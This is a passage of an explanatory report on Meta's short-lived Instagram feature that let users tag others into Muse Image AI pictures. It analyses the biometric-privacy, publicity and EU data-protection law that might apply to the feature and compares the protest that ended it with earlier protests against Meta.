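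An untouched switch is plainly not a written release, so if BIPA applied to tagging, Meta would have very little defence on consent. The argument would be about whether Meta AI scanned Elena's face within the meaning of the act. Greg scanned nothing, so she would have no BIPA claim against him.

Meta has paid more than $2.1 billion to settle three earlier disputes about biometric data.

| Who sued | What they alleged | Settlement |
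|---|---|---|
| Facebook users in Illinois | Facebook's Tag Suggestions scanned faces in photos to propose names | $650 million, final approval in 2021 |
| Instagram users in Illinois | Instagram collected their biometric data without consent | $68.5 million in 2023 |
| The state of Texas | Facebook captured biometric data from users' photos and videos without permission | $1.4 billion in 2024 |

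The Texas suit relied on the state's biometric law, which only the attorney general can enforce. The state alleged that Texans "were oblivious" to what Facebook was doing, according to Fortune (2022). When the Instagram suit began, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2020) that it was "baseless" because Instagram did not use face recognition. Biometric Update's *Meta scores biometric privacy lawsuit win over Facebook non-users* reports that Meta still paid, and claimants received cheques for $32.56.

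These sums show that Meta considers such suits dangerous. They do not establish that its practices were illegal, because a settlement ends a case without a ruling on that question. Some rulings made during these cases are more useful to Elena. In the Tag Suggestions case, Facebook argued that users had agreed to be governed by California law and so could not sue under an Illinois act. The judge disagreed and applied Illinois law (Fortune, 2016). Meta's terms could still matter in other ways. Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says* reports that in September 2026 a different judge, who had not yet ruled on Meta's request to dismiss a suit about voices, said that the company's terms would be "controlling".

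The ruling most helpful to Meta came in June 2024. Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account, sued because friends had uploaded photos of him and Facebook's Tag Suggestions had processed his face. The software turned every face it found into a "face signature", a string of numbers representing that image. The federal appeals court for the western states held that these signatures could not identify anybody, so BIPA did not cover them.

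Zellmer lost, but part of the decision favours people in his position. The lower court had ruled for Meta because the company could not practically get consent from everyone in every uploaded photo. According to Biometric Update, the appeals court rejected that reasoning because the act protects everyone whose biometric data a company holds, whether or not they have an account. Someone in Elena's photos would therefore have the same rights as Elena if Meta scanned their face in a way that could identify them.

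How the law applies to tagging depends mainly on that condition. Meta would argue that Muse Image turned Elena's photos into numbers to draw a picture, and that these numbers, like face signatures, could not identify her. Elena would argue that numbers accurate enough to reproduce her face must describe its geometry. Neither argument is clearly right, because Meta has not disclosed what its software did with the photos. If it compared faces across her account to work out which one was hers, Elena's case would be much stronger, because that is much closer to recognising a person.

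Courts are considering the same question in other cases. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to throw out an Illinois woman's claim that Meta had collected her voiceprint, because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. A suit against Google is a closer parallel. Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, reports that a man named Adams uploaded his photo to Google's Gemini, asked it to edit the picture, and then sued, alleging that Google had scanned his face without written consent. If Adams can win after choosing to give Gemini his photo, Elena's claim should be easier to win because she made no such choice.

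Meta has sometimes avoided these risks by not offering features in certain states. Loevy & Loevy allege that it withheld an AI voice translation feature only in Illinois and Texas. Reports on the tagging feature mention no similar exclusion.

### The suit that names Muse Image

On 4 September 2026, eight weeks after Meta withdrew tagging, two fathers and their children sued the company in federal court in Chicago. Francisco Alvarez and his son live in Illinois, and Jeremy Wahl and his daughter live in California. Their law firm, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), announced the case (No. 1:26-cv-10773) in a press release that names Muse Image.

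The plaintiffs allege that Meta used photos from Facebook and Instagram to develop and test NameTag, an unreleased face recognition system for its smart glasses. Most coverage of the suit focused on NameTag rather than Muse Image, which is not the main target. WIRED had found inactive code for NameTag in the Meta AI app in June, according to The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026).

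The plaintiffs allege that Meta trained Muse Image and the older model Emu on users' photos. Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) summarises the 66-page complaint as alleging that the models retained facial information about identity in their mathematical representations. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta can extract and store biometric information whenever someone submits a picture containing a face to one of its models.

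Neither the law firm's announcement nor the news reports mention the tagging feature. The allegation about prompts could still apply to it, because tagging most likely attached a person's photos to the prompt. Elena also falls within the proposed national class, which presumably includes most of the US population. It covers people in the United States whose images anyone has uploaded to Facebook or Instagram, or submitted to Meta's AI models in prompts, since 4 September 2021.

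The plaintiffs rely on BIPA, section 3344, California's older judge-made right of publicity, and the right to privacy in California's constitution. They want damages and an order to stop the practices. Meta said in a statement quoted in AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* that the suit is "without merit and misrepresents" its work. Meta has also said it has not released NameTag to consumers.

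The case is at an early stage. In November Meta asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss what appears to be this suit, although the public summary of Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* does not name the case. Meta argued that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their particular photos, and that BIPA does not apply to it because the act exempts financial institutions and Meta has a financial services subsidiary.

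The first argument is a serious problem for a claim about training, since nobody outside Meta can tell which photos it used. It would be a weaker defence against someone in Elena's position, because she has a picture with her face in it and Meta may well have a record of Greg typing her username.

The exemption argument could end the BIPA claims. The exemption covers institutions subject to a federal law on financial privacy, and the judge has to decide whether one subsidiary can exempt a social media company. The law firm Dorsey sees a May 2026 appeals ruling, *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services*, as a sign that courts may be becoming friendlier to BIPA defendants. The firm also describes the exemption as a source of uncertainty for companies outside finance.

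No ruling on Meta's request has appeared, and the court has not yet certified the classes, which would allow the families to sue on behalf of everyone else. Certification is possible. Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026) reported that in June another federal judge in Illinois certified three classes of iPhone users who accuse Apple of collecting face data through its Photos app. The Chicago judge also need not follow the 2024 decision on face signatures, because an appeals court for a different region issued it.

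### Two federal measures

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, would help Elena only if the picture were sexual. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of someone without their consent, including an AI-made one that a reasonable person could not tell from a real photo. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

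So Greg could go to prison for posting a nude fake of Elena, and Meta would have to take it down from Instagram. But the act does not give Elena a right to sue either of them. It covers only nudity and sexual acts, so it would not apply to a picture of her in a bikini or the one of her smoking.

The NO FAKES Act would apply much more directly to the dispute over tagging. It would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice or likeness, including still images, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. A living adult could license such replicas only through a signed, written agreement with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A setting that Meta had turned on could not meet that standard. The bill would also make companies liable for services designed primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of particular people. Meta would say that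 Muse Image is a general tool, but Elena would say that the tagging feature was designed primarily to produce such replicas.

The bill has not become law, as far as public reports show. Its sponsors reintroduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2025, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. No general federal rule of this kind existed when Meta launched tagging.

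### If Elena lives in France

There is no evidence that Meta ever offered tagging in the European Union. The Decoder wrote in July that it was uncertain whether the feature would launch there, and that Meta had announced no adjustments for European privacy law. But Engadget's reporter found that the reuse setting was turned on for an account in France. If a user in Ohio could tag someone in Lyon, Meta was processing a European user's data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would very probably apply.

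Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, which includes recognisable photos. Consent is one such basis, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action.

The EU's highest court applied this standard in *Planet49* (2019). A German company ran an online prize draw whose entry page had a pre-ticked box for consent to cookies that would track the player's browsing. Players had to untick it to refuse. The court held that this was not valid consent, because nobody can tell whether a person who leaves the box ticked has agreed to the cookies or never noticed the box.

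Meta's setting was worse than Planet49's box in that Elena would have had to look through a menu to find it, while Planet49's players had the box on the page in front of them. The switch also covered both remixes and AI pictures, which makes it hard to call her consent specific. No court has applied *Planet49* to tagging, but Meta almost certainly could not have relied on consent in Europe.

The GDPR allows a company to use personal data without consent for its "legitimate interests", if the use is necessary for those interests and the person's own interests do not outweigh them. Meta has relied on this basis to train AI on Europeans' public posts. An opt-out can be lawful on this basis, so The Decoder's view that an opt-out approach probably would not hold up in the EU is too broad as a general rule.

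It might not be lawful for tagging, however. Meta could argue that it excluded minors, used filters and provided the switch. But courts also consider what people can reasonably expect. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service was free. Elena had even less reason to expect a stranger to create an invented picture of her. A company must also tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose, which Meta apparently did not do. Meta would probably have lost on these points, though a regulator might have let it try again with clear notice.

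European law is also stricter about what happens after a refusal. If a company relies on consent, withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Instagram included Elena by default, and opting out took her about six taps. If a company relies on legitimate interests instead, people can object, and it must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. In either case, Elena could ask Meta to erase its copy of Greg's picture. Meta would then have difficulty defending Instagram's rule that existing AI pictures stay when someone opts out. To get compensation, she would have to prove that Meta broke the law and that this caused her damage, which can be emotional.

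The GDPR mostly doesn't apply to Greg if he acts purely privately, because it exempts personal and household activities. However, since 2024 it has been an offence in France to share an AI-made picture of a person without their consent, unless the picture is obviously artificial or labelled as such. Greg could face up to two years in prison and a €45,000 fine for sharing one online, although French prosecutors would have trouble pursuing him in Ohio.

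### Labels under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires deepfakes to be labelled, a duty that The Decoder reported would apply from 2 August 2026. Meta withdrew tagging 23 days earlier, so the duty never applied to the feature, but it matters for pictures people in the EU make with Muse Image now.

The act requires the company that supplies an image generator to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses the generator to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, in a way that people can notice. The Decoder called it an open question whether an invisible watermark such as Content Seal is enough. The watermark may satisfy the supplier's duty if it is reliable enough, but it can hardly satisfy the user's duty to tell people, because they cannot see it.

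The disclosure duty has a large gap because it does not apply to people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Greg could send his friends the picture of Elena without a label, though an advertising agency would have to label it. The act also does not require anyone to ask the person pictured for permission, since it is about whether viewers know a picture is fake.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable mark, and lawmakers then negotiated the length of that delay. The proposal did not postpone the duty to disclose deepfakes.

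### What regulators and legislators did

No regulator has publicly announced an investigation into the tagging feature. CMS wrote after the withdrawal that users and regulators increasingly expect advance notice and genuine opt-in, but it did not name a regulator that had acted. Australian politician Allegra Spender's criticism was not an official measure. Three days is a very short time for an agency to open a case.

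The most closely related official action concerns Meta's smart glasses. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation into them in May 2026, according to EPIC's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* (2026), and more than 70 advocacy groups had warned Meta against adding face recognition to them. The investigation began before Muse Image was released to the public.

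The Federal Trade Commission is the American regulator with the most obvious reason to question Meta. In a 2019 settlement with the Commission that also cost it $5 billion, Facebook agreed to get users' express consent before using face recognition in ways that went materially beyond what it had told them. Most of the settlement's other limits on sharing cover information that users had kept private, so they would not help someone whose photos were public. The face recognition clause might help, but only if Meta's software recognised faces when it searched a tagged account for the right person.

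## Why Meta gave way, and how other protests ended

No court or regulator had ordered Meta to act when it removed the tagging feature on 10 July. People who objected could complain, opt out or hint at a lawsuit, and within 77 hours Meta had dropped a feature it had just advertised. Its only public explanation was that it had heard "the feedback", and it did not say whose.

### The protest, day by day

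The protest began on launch day, Tuesday 7 July, when WIRED explained how to opt out. Users then shared the steps in their own posts, which suited the protest because a single post could tell followers that the feature existed and show them how to opt out. Meta had apparently not messaged account holders, so many people probably first learned of the feature from a friend's post.

The talent agency CAA published its objection on Wednesday. According to Pixsy, it also raised its concerns with Meta directly, which ordinary users can't easily do. That private conversation may have influenced Meta more than the public statement, but neither side has described it.

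On Thursday the actors' union SAG-AFTRA posted its own opt-out instructions on X for its members and all other Instagram users. In a statement quoted by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, the union called Meta's approach "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment". Engadget published a guide to the setting the same day, with a headline about how to "block Meta".

Some of the best-known objections are harder to date. Hannah Einbinder, who won an Emmy for the comedy *Hacks*, told people on Instagram that the feature had come on automatically and that they should turn it off. Reuters reported this on Friday without giving the day of the post. The following Monday, AdNews printed a statement by the Australian MP Allegra Spender that began, "I just heard about Meta's new AI image generation tool". Tagging ended at 8:45 on Saturday morning, Sydney time, so Spender probably made the statement by Friday.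 Privacy campaigners also objected, including Public Citizen in the United States and Privacy International in Britain.

By Friday, Kanchwala reported, some users were complaining that their switches had turned back on by themselves. Even if this was a rare bug, it was badly timed, because Meta's main answer to critics was that anyone could opt out.

Alexandr Wang, whose division built Muse Image, told Axios before the withdrawal that "We're definitely receiving a lot of the feedback" and that Meta was being thoughtful about the product's next steps. In the same article, Meta still officially defended its safeguards, but Wang's quoted remarks did not repeat that defence or argue that the default was right. Meta may have already decided to remove the feature, or its executives may still have been arguing about it, but the remarks show that the complaints had reached the head of the division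 within three days.

SAG-AFTRA thanked Meta for removing the feature, calling it "the responsible thing to do". The record shows who objected and roughly when, but nobody has published a count of the protest posts, the people who opted out or the accounts that went private.

### Four explanations for the retreat

Stan credited the film industry, under a headline ending "Hollywood had had enough". The order of events fits this explanation, since CAA objected on Wednesday, SAG-AFTRA objected on Thursday and Meta gave way on Friday. Meta also has practical reasons to stay on good terms with creative people, whose accounts bring audiences to Instagram. Instagram's *New Effects in Stories from Meta AI* (2026) describes how Meta had recruited five creators to design effects for Stories for the same launch.

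But the order of events would look the same if Meta had been responding to ordinary users, who were complaining at least as early. Lindsay listed social media users ahead of CAA and SAG-AFTRA when reporting the withdrawal. Meta also did more than a deal with Hollywood required. It removed the feature for everyone, when it could have exempted well-known performers or given both organisations the opt-in they had asked for. Full removal may have been the simplest way to satisfy the agency and the union, so it doesn't rule out their influence, but it isn't particular evidence that they decided the matter.

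Fear of lawsuits is a plausible motive, but there is very little direct evidence for it. Meta had already paid more than $2.1 billion to settle disputes about biometric data, and its lawyers presumably had those cases in mind before the launch. The law did not change between Tuesday and Friday, but the chance of a lawsuit may have risen, because many people learned from the protest that strangers could make pictures of them. Stopping early would also have limited the number of pictures that anyone could sue over.

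However, the suit that names Muse Image came eight weeks later and is mainly about another product. The law firm CMS published its commentary on 29 July, almost three weeks after Meta removed tagging, and attributed the withdrawal to criticism from users and organisations. Meta's silence about the law is weak evidence either way, because a company that feared being sued would be unlikely to say so.

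The third possibility is that Meta was protecting the launch. Axios' *Meta's AI catch-up effort gets a new look* (2026) described Muse Image on launch day as the latest test of Meta's effort to catch up with its AI rivals. Meta had spent heavily on that effort, including $14.3 billion in 2025 for a 49% stake in Scale AI, Wang's data company. The model also ranked second on the Arena leaderboard.

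By Thursday the dispute over tagging was appearing in coverage of Meta's other products. That day the company released Muse Spark 1.1, an update to its language model. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, called the results of the new visual models impressive, then turned immediately to the outrage among Instagram users. Meanwhile, SAG-AFTRA was telling people to opt out of "Muse Image" by name, so people could first hear of the model through a warning, which Meta would not have wanted when it was trying to get them to use it.

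Meta also had an advertising business to protect. According to PPC Land, more than 8 million advertisers were using its AI tools to make adverts by the end of March 2026, about double the number four months earlier. Muse Image was due to join those tools within weeks. Meta wanted the model to reduce its reliance on Midjourney, an outside image generator, according to EMARKETER's *Meta brings Muse Image to Instagram and WhatsApp*. Meta therefore had a motive to protect the model's reputation, though this doesn't show that anyone at the company acted on it.

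Finally, Meta lost little by dropping the feature. Instagram had announced tagging near the end of its post, after the new effects, a redesigned menu for choosing them and the work with creators, none of which depended on tagging. Repairing the feature would have been harder than removing it, because tagging shared its switches with remixes and other kinds of reuse. Turning those switches off for everybody would have disrupted features that people already used. To add a separate switch, Meta would have had to design and explain it while the protest went on.

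Meta had little to lose by removing tagging, which explains why it didn't fix the feature instead, but not why it acted at all. The most convincing explanation is that a minor feature was hurting the reputation of an important product and putting its launch at risk, and Meta could remove the feature without changing the rest of the product. Hollywood probably mattered because it drew more attention to the protest, and legal risk gave Meta another reason to give way. Internal messages could disprove this explanation, but none are public.

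### Other protests against Meta

Meta and Instagram had backed down before. The cases below include one in which Meta stopped for nearly a year and then went ahead.

| What Meta introduced | Who objected | How soon it gave way | What went | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms letting businesses pay to use Instagram users' photos in promotions, December 2012 | Users, photographers, *National Geographic* | 3 days after publishing them | The new advertising wording | Most other new terms, including compulsory arbitration |
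| AI-run profiles on Facebook and Instagram, 2023 | Social media users | About a week after an interview drew attention to them, January 2025 | The remaining profiles, about a dozen | A tool for users to make their own chatbots |
| Inactive face recognition code in the Meta AI app, by January 2026 | Privacy advocates | 1 day after a detailed report, June 2026 | Nearly all the code | A few fragments |
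| Tagging, July 2026 | Users, CAA, SAG-AFTRA, privacy groups | 3 days after launch | Tagging | Muse Image, the reuse setting and, most likely, finished pictures |
| AI training on Europeans' public posts, announced 2024 | noyb, consumer groups, regulators | 8 days after noyb's complaints | Nothing permanently | The training, which began in May 2025, and a form for objecting |

The 2012 dispute is the closest in subject to the one over tagging. Facebook had bought Instagram that year, and Instagram's new terms would have let businesses pay to show users' names, likenesses and photos in promotions without paying the users. *National Geographic* suspended its account in protest. Instagram's chief executive apologised, and the company restored its earlier wording on advertising. That wording already allowed adverts alongside users' content, so the protesters stopped Instagram from extending its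 powers but didn't reduce the ones it had.

The AI profiles had been online for more than a year before many people noticed them. Meta launched 28 in 2023, most based on celebrities, and scrapped the celebrity ones in August 2024 because few users were interested, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta deletes its AI-powered Facebook and Instagram profiles following criticism* (2025). The rest were labelled "AI managed by Meta", and users could not block them. Then Connor Hayes, a Meta vice president, told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do, with biographies and profile pictures.

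The criticism that followed was partly about the plan Hayes had described, but Meta withdrew only the old profiles. It said they came from an early experiment and that it was deleting them to fix the bug that stopped people from blocking them. Deleting them let Meta remove part of what people were complaining about without giving up the plan.

The face recognition case is unusual because the public had never used the system. WIRED reported in June 2026 that Meta had put much of NameTag, its face recognition system for smart glasses, into an app installed on more than 50 million phones. NameTag would have converted faces into biometric signatures and compared them with signatures stored on the user's device. Meta's head of communications, Andy Stone, replied that "the feature does not exist". A day after the report, Meta released a version of the app without the recognition software or the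 alert that would have told wearers whom they were looking at.

Meta did not immediately explain why it had removed the code, or say whether it had planned to do so before the report or still intended to pursue NameTag. The timing strongly suggests that the report caused the removal, but Meta made no promise about face recognition. A menu label and a dormant link to a recognised person's profile remained in the app.

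### The dispute over training

The dispute over AI training took longer and ended differently. In 2024 Meta told Europeans that from 26 June it would train on adults' public posts, using "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its legal basis. On 6 June the privacy group noyb filed complaints with regulators in 11 European countries. Meta paused the plan on 14 June, after the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, asked it to wait.

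In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that legitimate interests could justify training an AI model if a company met certain conditions. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead. The Irish regulator noted that Meta had improved its notices and made its objection form easier to use, and did not block the plan. A consumer organisation from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia then asked a court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later.

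The Cologne case was an urgent application, so the court did not hold a full trial. Still, the decisions of 2024 and 2025 took away the campaigners' most effective means of pressure. Their protest had won nearly a year's delay, better notice and an easier way to object, but not the opt-in that noyb wanted.

Users elsewhere had less protection. IBTimes UK's *Meta To Use Public Photos and Posts To Train AI* reported that Americans had no built-in way to opt out and that Meta had already used public posts in its models. In New Zealand, the consumer group Consumer NZ told readers that the only way to opt out was to delete their Meta accounts. Meta also paused training in Britain in 2024 and later resumed it. The British consumer group Which? warns that adults' public posts are available for training by default and that Meta may not honour requests to opt out.

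### Why protest worked against tagging and not against training

Meta paused European training eight days after noyb's complaints, almost as quickly as it withdrew tagging, but unlike tagging, the training later resumed.

How much each disputed feature or policy mattered to Meta's business better explains the outcomes. Instagram carried no adverts in December 2012, so restoring the old wording cost it no existing income. Few people liked the AI profiles, NameTag was unreleased, and tagging was three days old. But Meta uses public posts to train the models its other AI products depend on, so giving them up would have affected all of those products.

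A protest also has a better chance when people can see what they are objecting to. One picture of a colleague as a pirate is enough to explain tagging, and the 2012 clause was short enough to quote. People whose photos were among a billion used in training have no similar example to show. NameTag is an exception, because users couldn't see it until reporters examined the app's code, yet Meta removed it faster than anything else.

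Official approval is another possible explanation, since Meta resumed training in Europe only after regulators and a court had considered it. Approval was probably decisive there, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Meta never paused training in the United States, where no court or regulator had approved it. Meta persisted in both places because training was commercially important, and the law explains why it paused only in Europe.

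In September 2006 Facebook introduced the News Feed, which gathered friends' activity onto one page. Hundreds of thousands of users joined groups against it. Within days Facebook apologised and added privacy controls, but it kept the feed, which became the centre of the service. This is consistent with Meta giving up minor features and adjusting major ones.

Six cases still can't establish a rule. They are well-known disputes, not a random sample, and small features that survived a protest are easier to forget. Most targets of the successful protests were new or little used, and Meta could remove each one separately, so it is impossible to tell which of these traits mattered most. A feature's importance is also hard to judge afterwards, because it looks minor once a company has given it up. If tagging had lasted a year and become popular, people might now describe it as central to Instagram.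 None of the six protests ended something that was already making Meta a lot of money, which would be a better test.

### Muse Image from July to December 2026

Meta went ahead with its business plans for Muse Image, adding the model to its advertising tools in July, Social Media Today reported. Advertisers could use it to restyle pictures, drawing on existing adverts, and to make still images from their videos. The protest therefore delayed the part of the rollout with the clearest commercial value by a few weeks at most, if at all.

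By late September Meta was also offering Muse Image to outside developers at $0.01 an image, for use in their own apps. The offer covers editing and combining images as well as making new ones, so users could presumably upload saved Instagram photos to such an app. Meta's July description of its Content Seal watermark mentions pictures made in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, so it is unclear whether pictures from other companies' apps carry the mark.

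The release status of Muse Video, the companion model for making videos, is harder to establish. In July Meta previewed the model but did not release it, although Weiss wrote that it had. The preview ranked third on Arena for making video from text, and Meta acknowledged weaknesses in matching sound to pictures and in showing fast movement. In late October the technical post still described the model as "coming soon", but this is weak evidence that it was unreleased, since companies often leave old announcements unchanged.

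The names make this more confusing. On 8 September Meta launched a personal AI agent, a program that carries out longer tasks for its user, and called it simply Muse. Users can give the agent a name and an avatar, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). In November Wang announced that people could turn their Muse avatars into dancing videos, which were coming to Instagram Stories, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*. Muse Video may produce these videos, but nothing published about them confirms it. As far as public reports show, Meta had not made Muse Video generally available under its own name by early December.

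Meta kept the reuse setting but changed its label. In July the label referred to reuse "on Instagram and with AI features". By October, Pixsy was quoting it as "Allow people to create with and reuse your content", which doesn't mention AI. Labels can vary between countries and versions of the app, so some users may see different wording. Someone who opened the menu for the first time and saw the October label would have less reason to connect the setting with AI pictures.

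By late November, Meta was telling users of the Meta AI app that they could type @ and a person's username to put that person in an image or video. This was arguably a return of tagging in an opt-in form. Users tag people the same way as in July, but the tag is part of the opt-in likeness tool and works only with that person's permission. A prompt can include at most two people. If a friend has no likeness yet, the user can send a request, and Meta asks the friend to create one. Vibes, Meta's app for AI videos, works the same way.

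This arrangement addresses several of the July complaints. People are notified when somebody posts a video that includes them, and they can see and delete any such video, even an unposted draft. Blocking someone stops that person from making more. Existing pictures and videos remain after a block, or after people delete their likeness, but the people in them can still delete them one by one.

The protest should not get credit for all of this, because the opt-in version may have existed before July. Meta's help page gives no starting date for these rules and does not mention Muse Image. Some evidence suggests that Meta was already considering this approach. In April, according to Madhyamam's *Instagram eyes AI likeness avatars with face-swap option for photos, videos*, a software researcher named Alessandro Paluzzi shared screenshots of an unreleased Instagram feature that would ask friends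 for consent before using their likenesses. Instagram had not confirmed the feature. If the screenshots were genuine, Meta was developing a version that required consent about three months before it launched the Muse Image tagging feature without that requirement.

There is no sign that the July version, which took photos from any eligible public account, has come back, but Meta has not promised to keep it withdrawn. Instagram's launch post now opens with the notice of withdrawal, though it still includes the original passage inviting people to mention friends' accounts for birthday cards and "group trip memes." At the end of the post, Instagram says it hopes to bring "more fun, engaging AI features like these" to more people soon.
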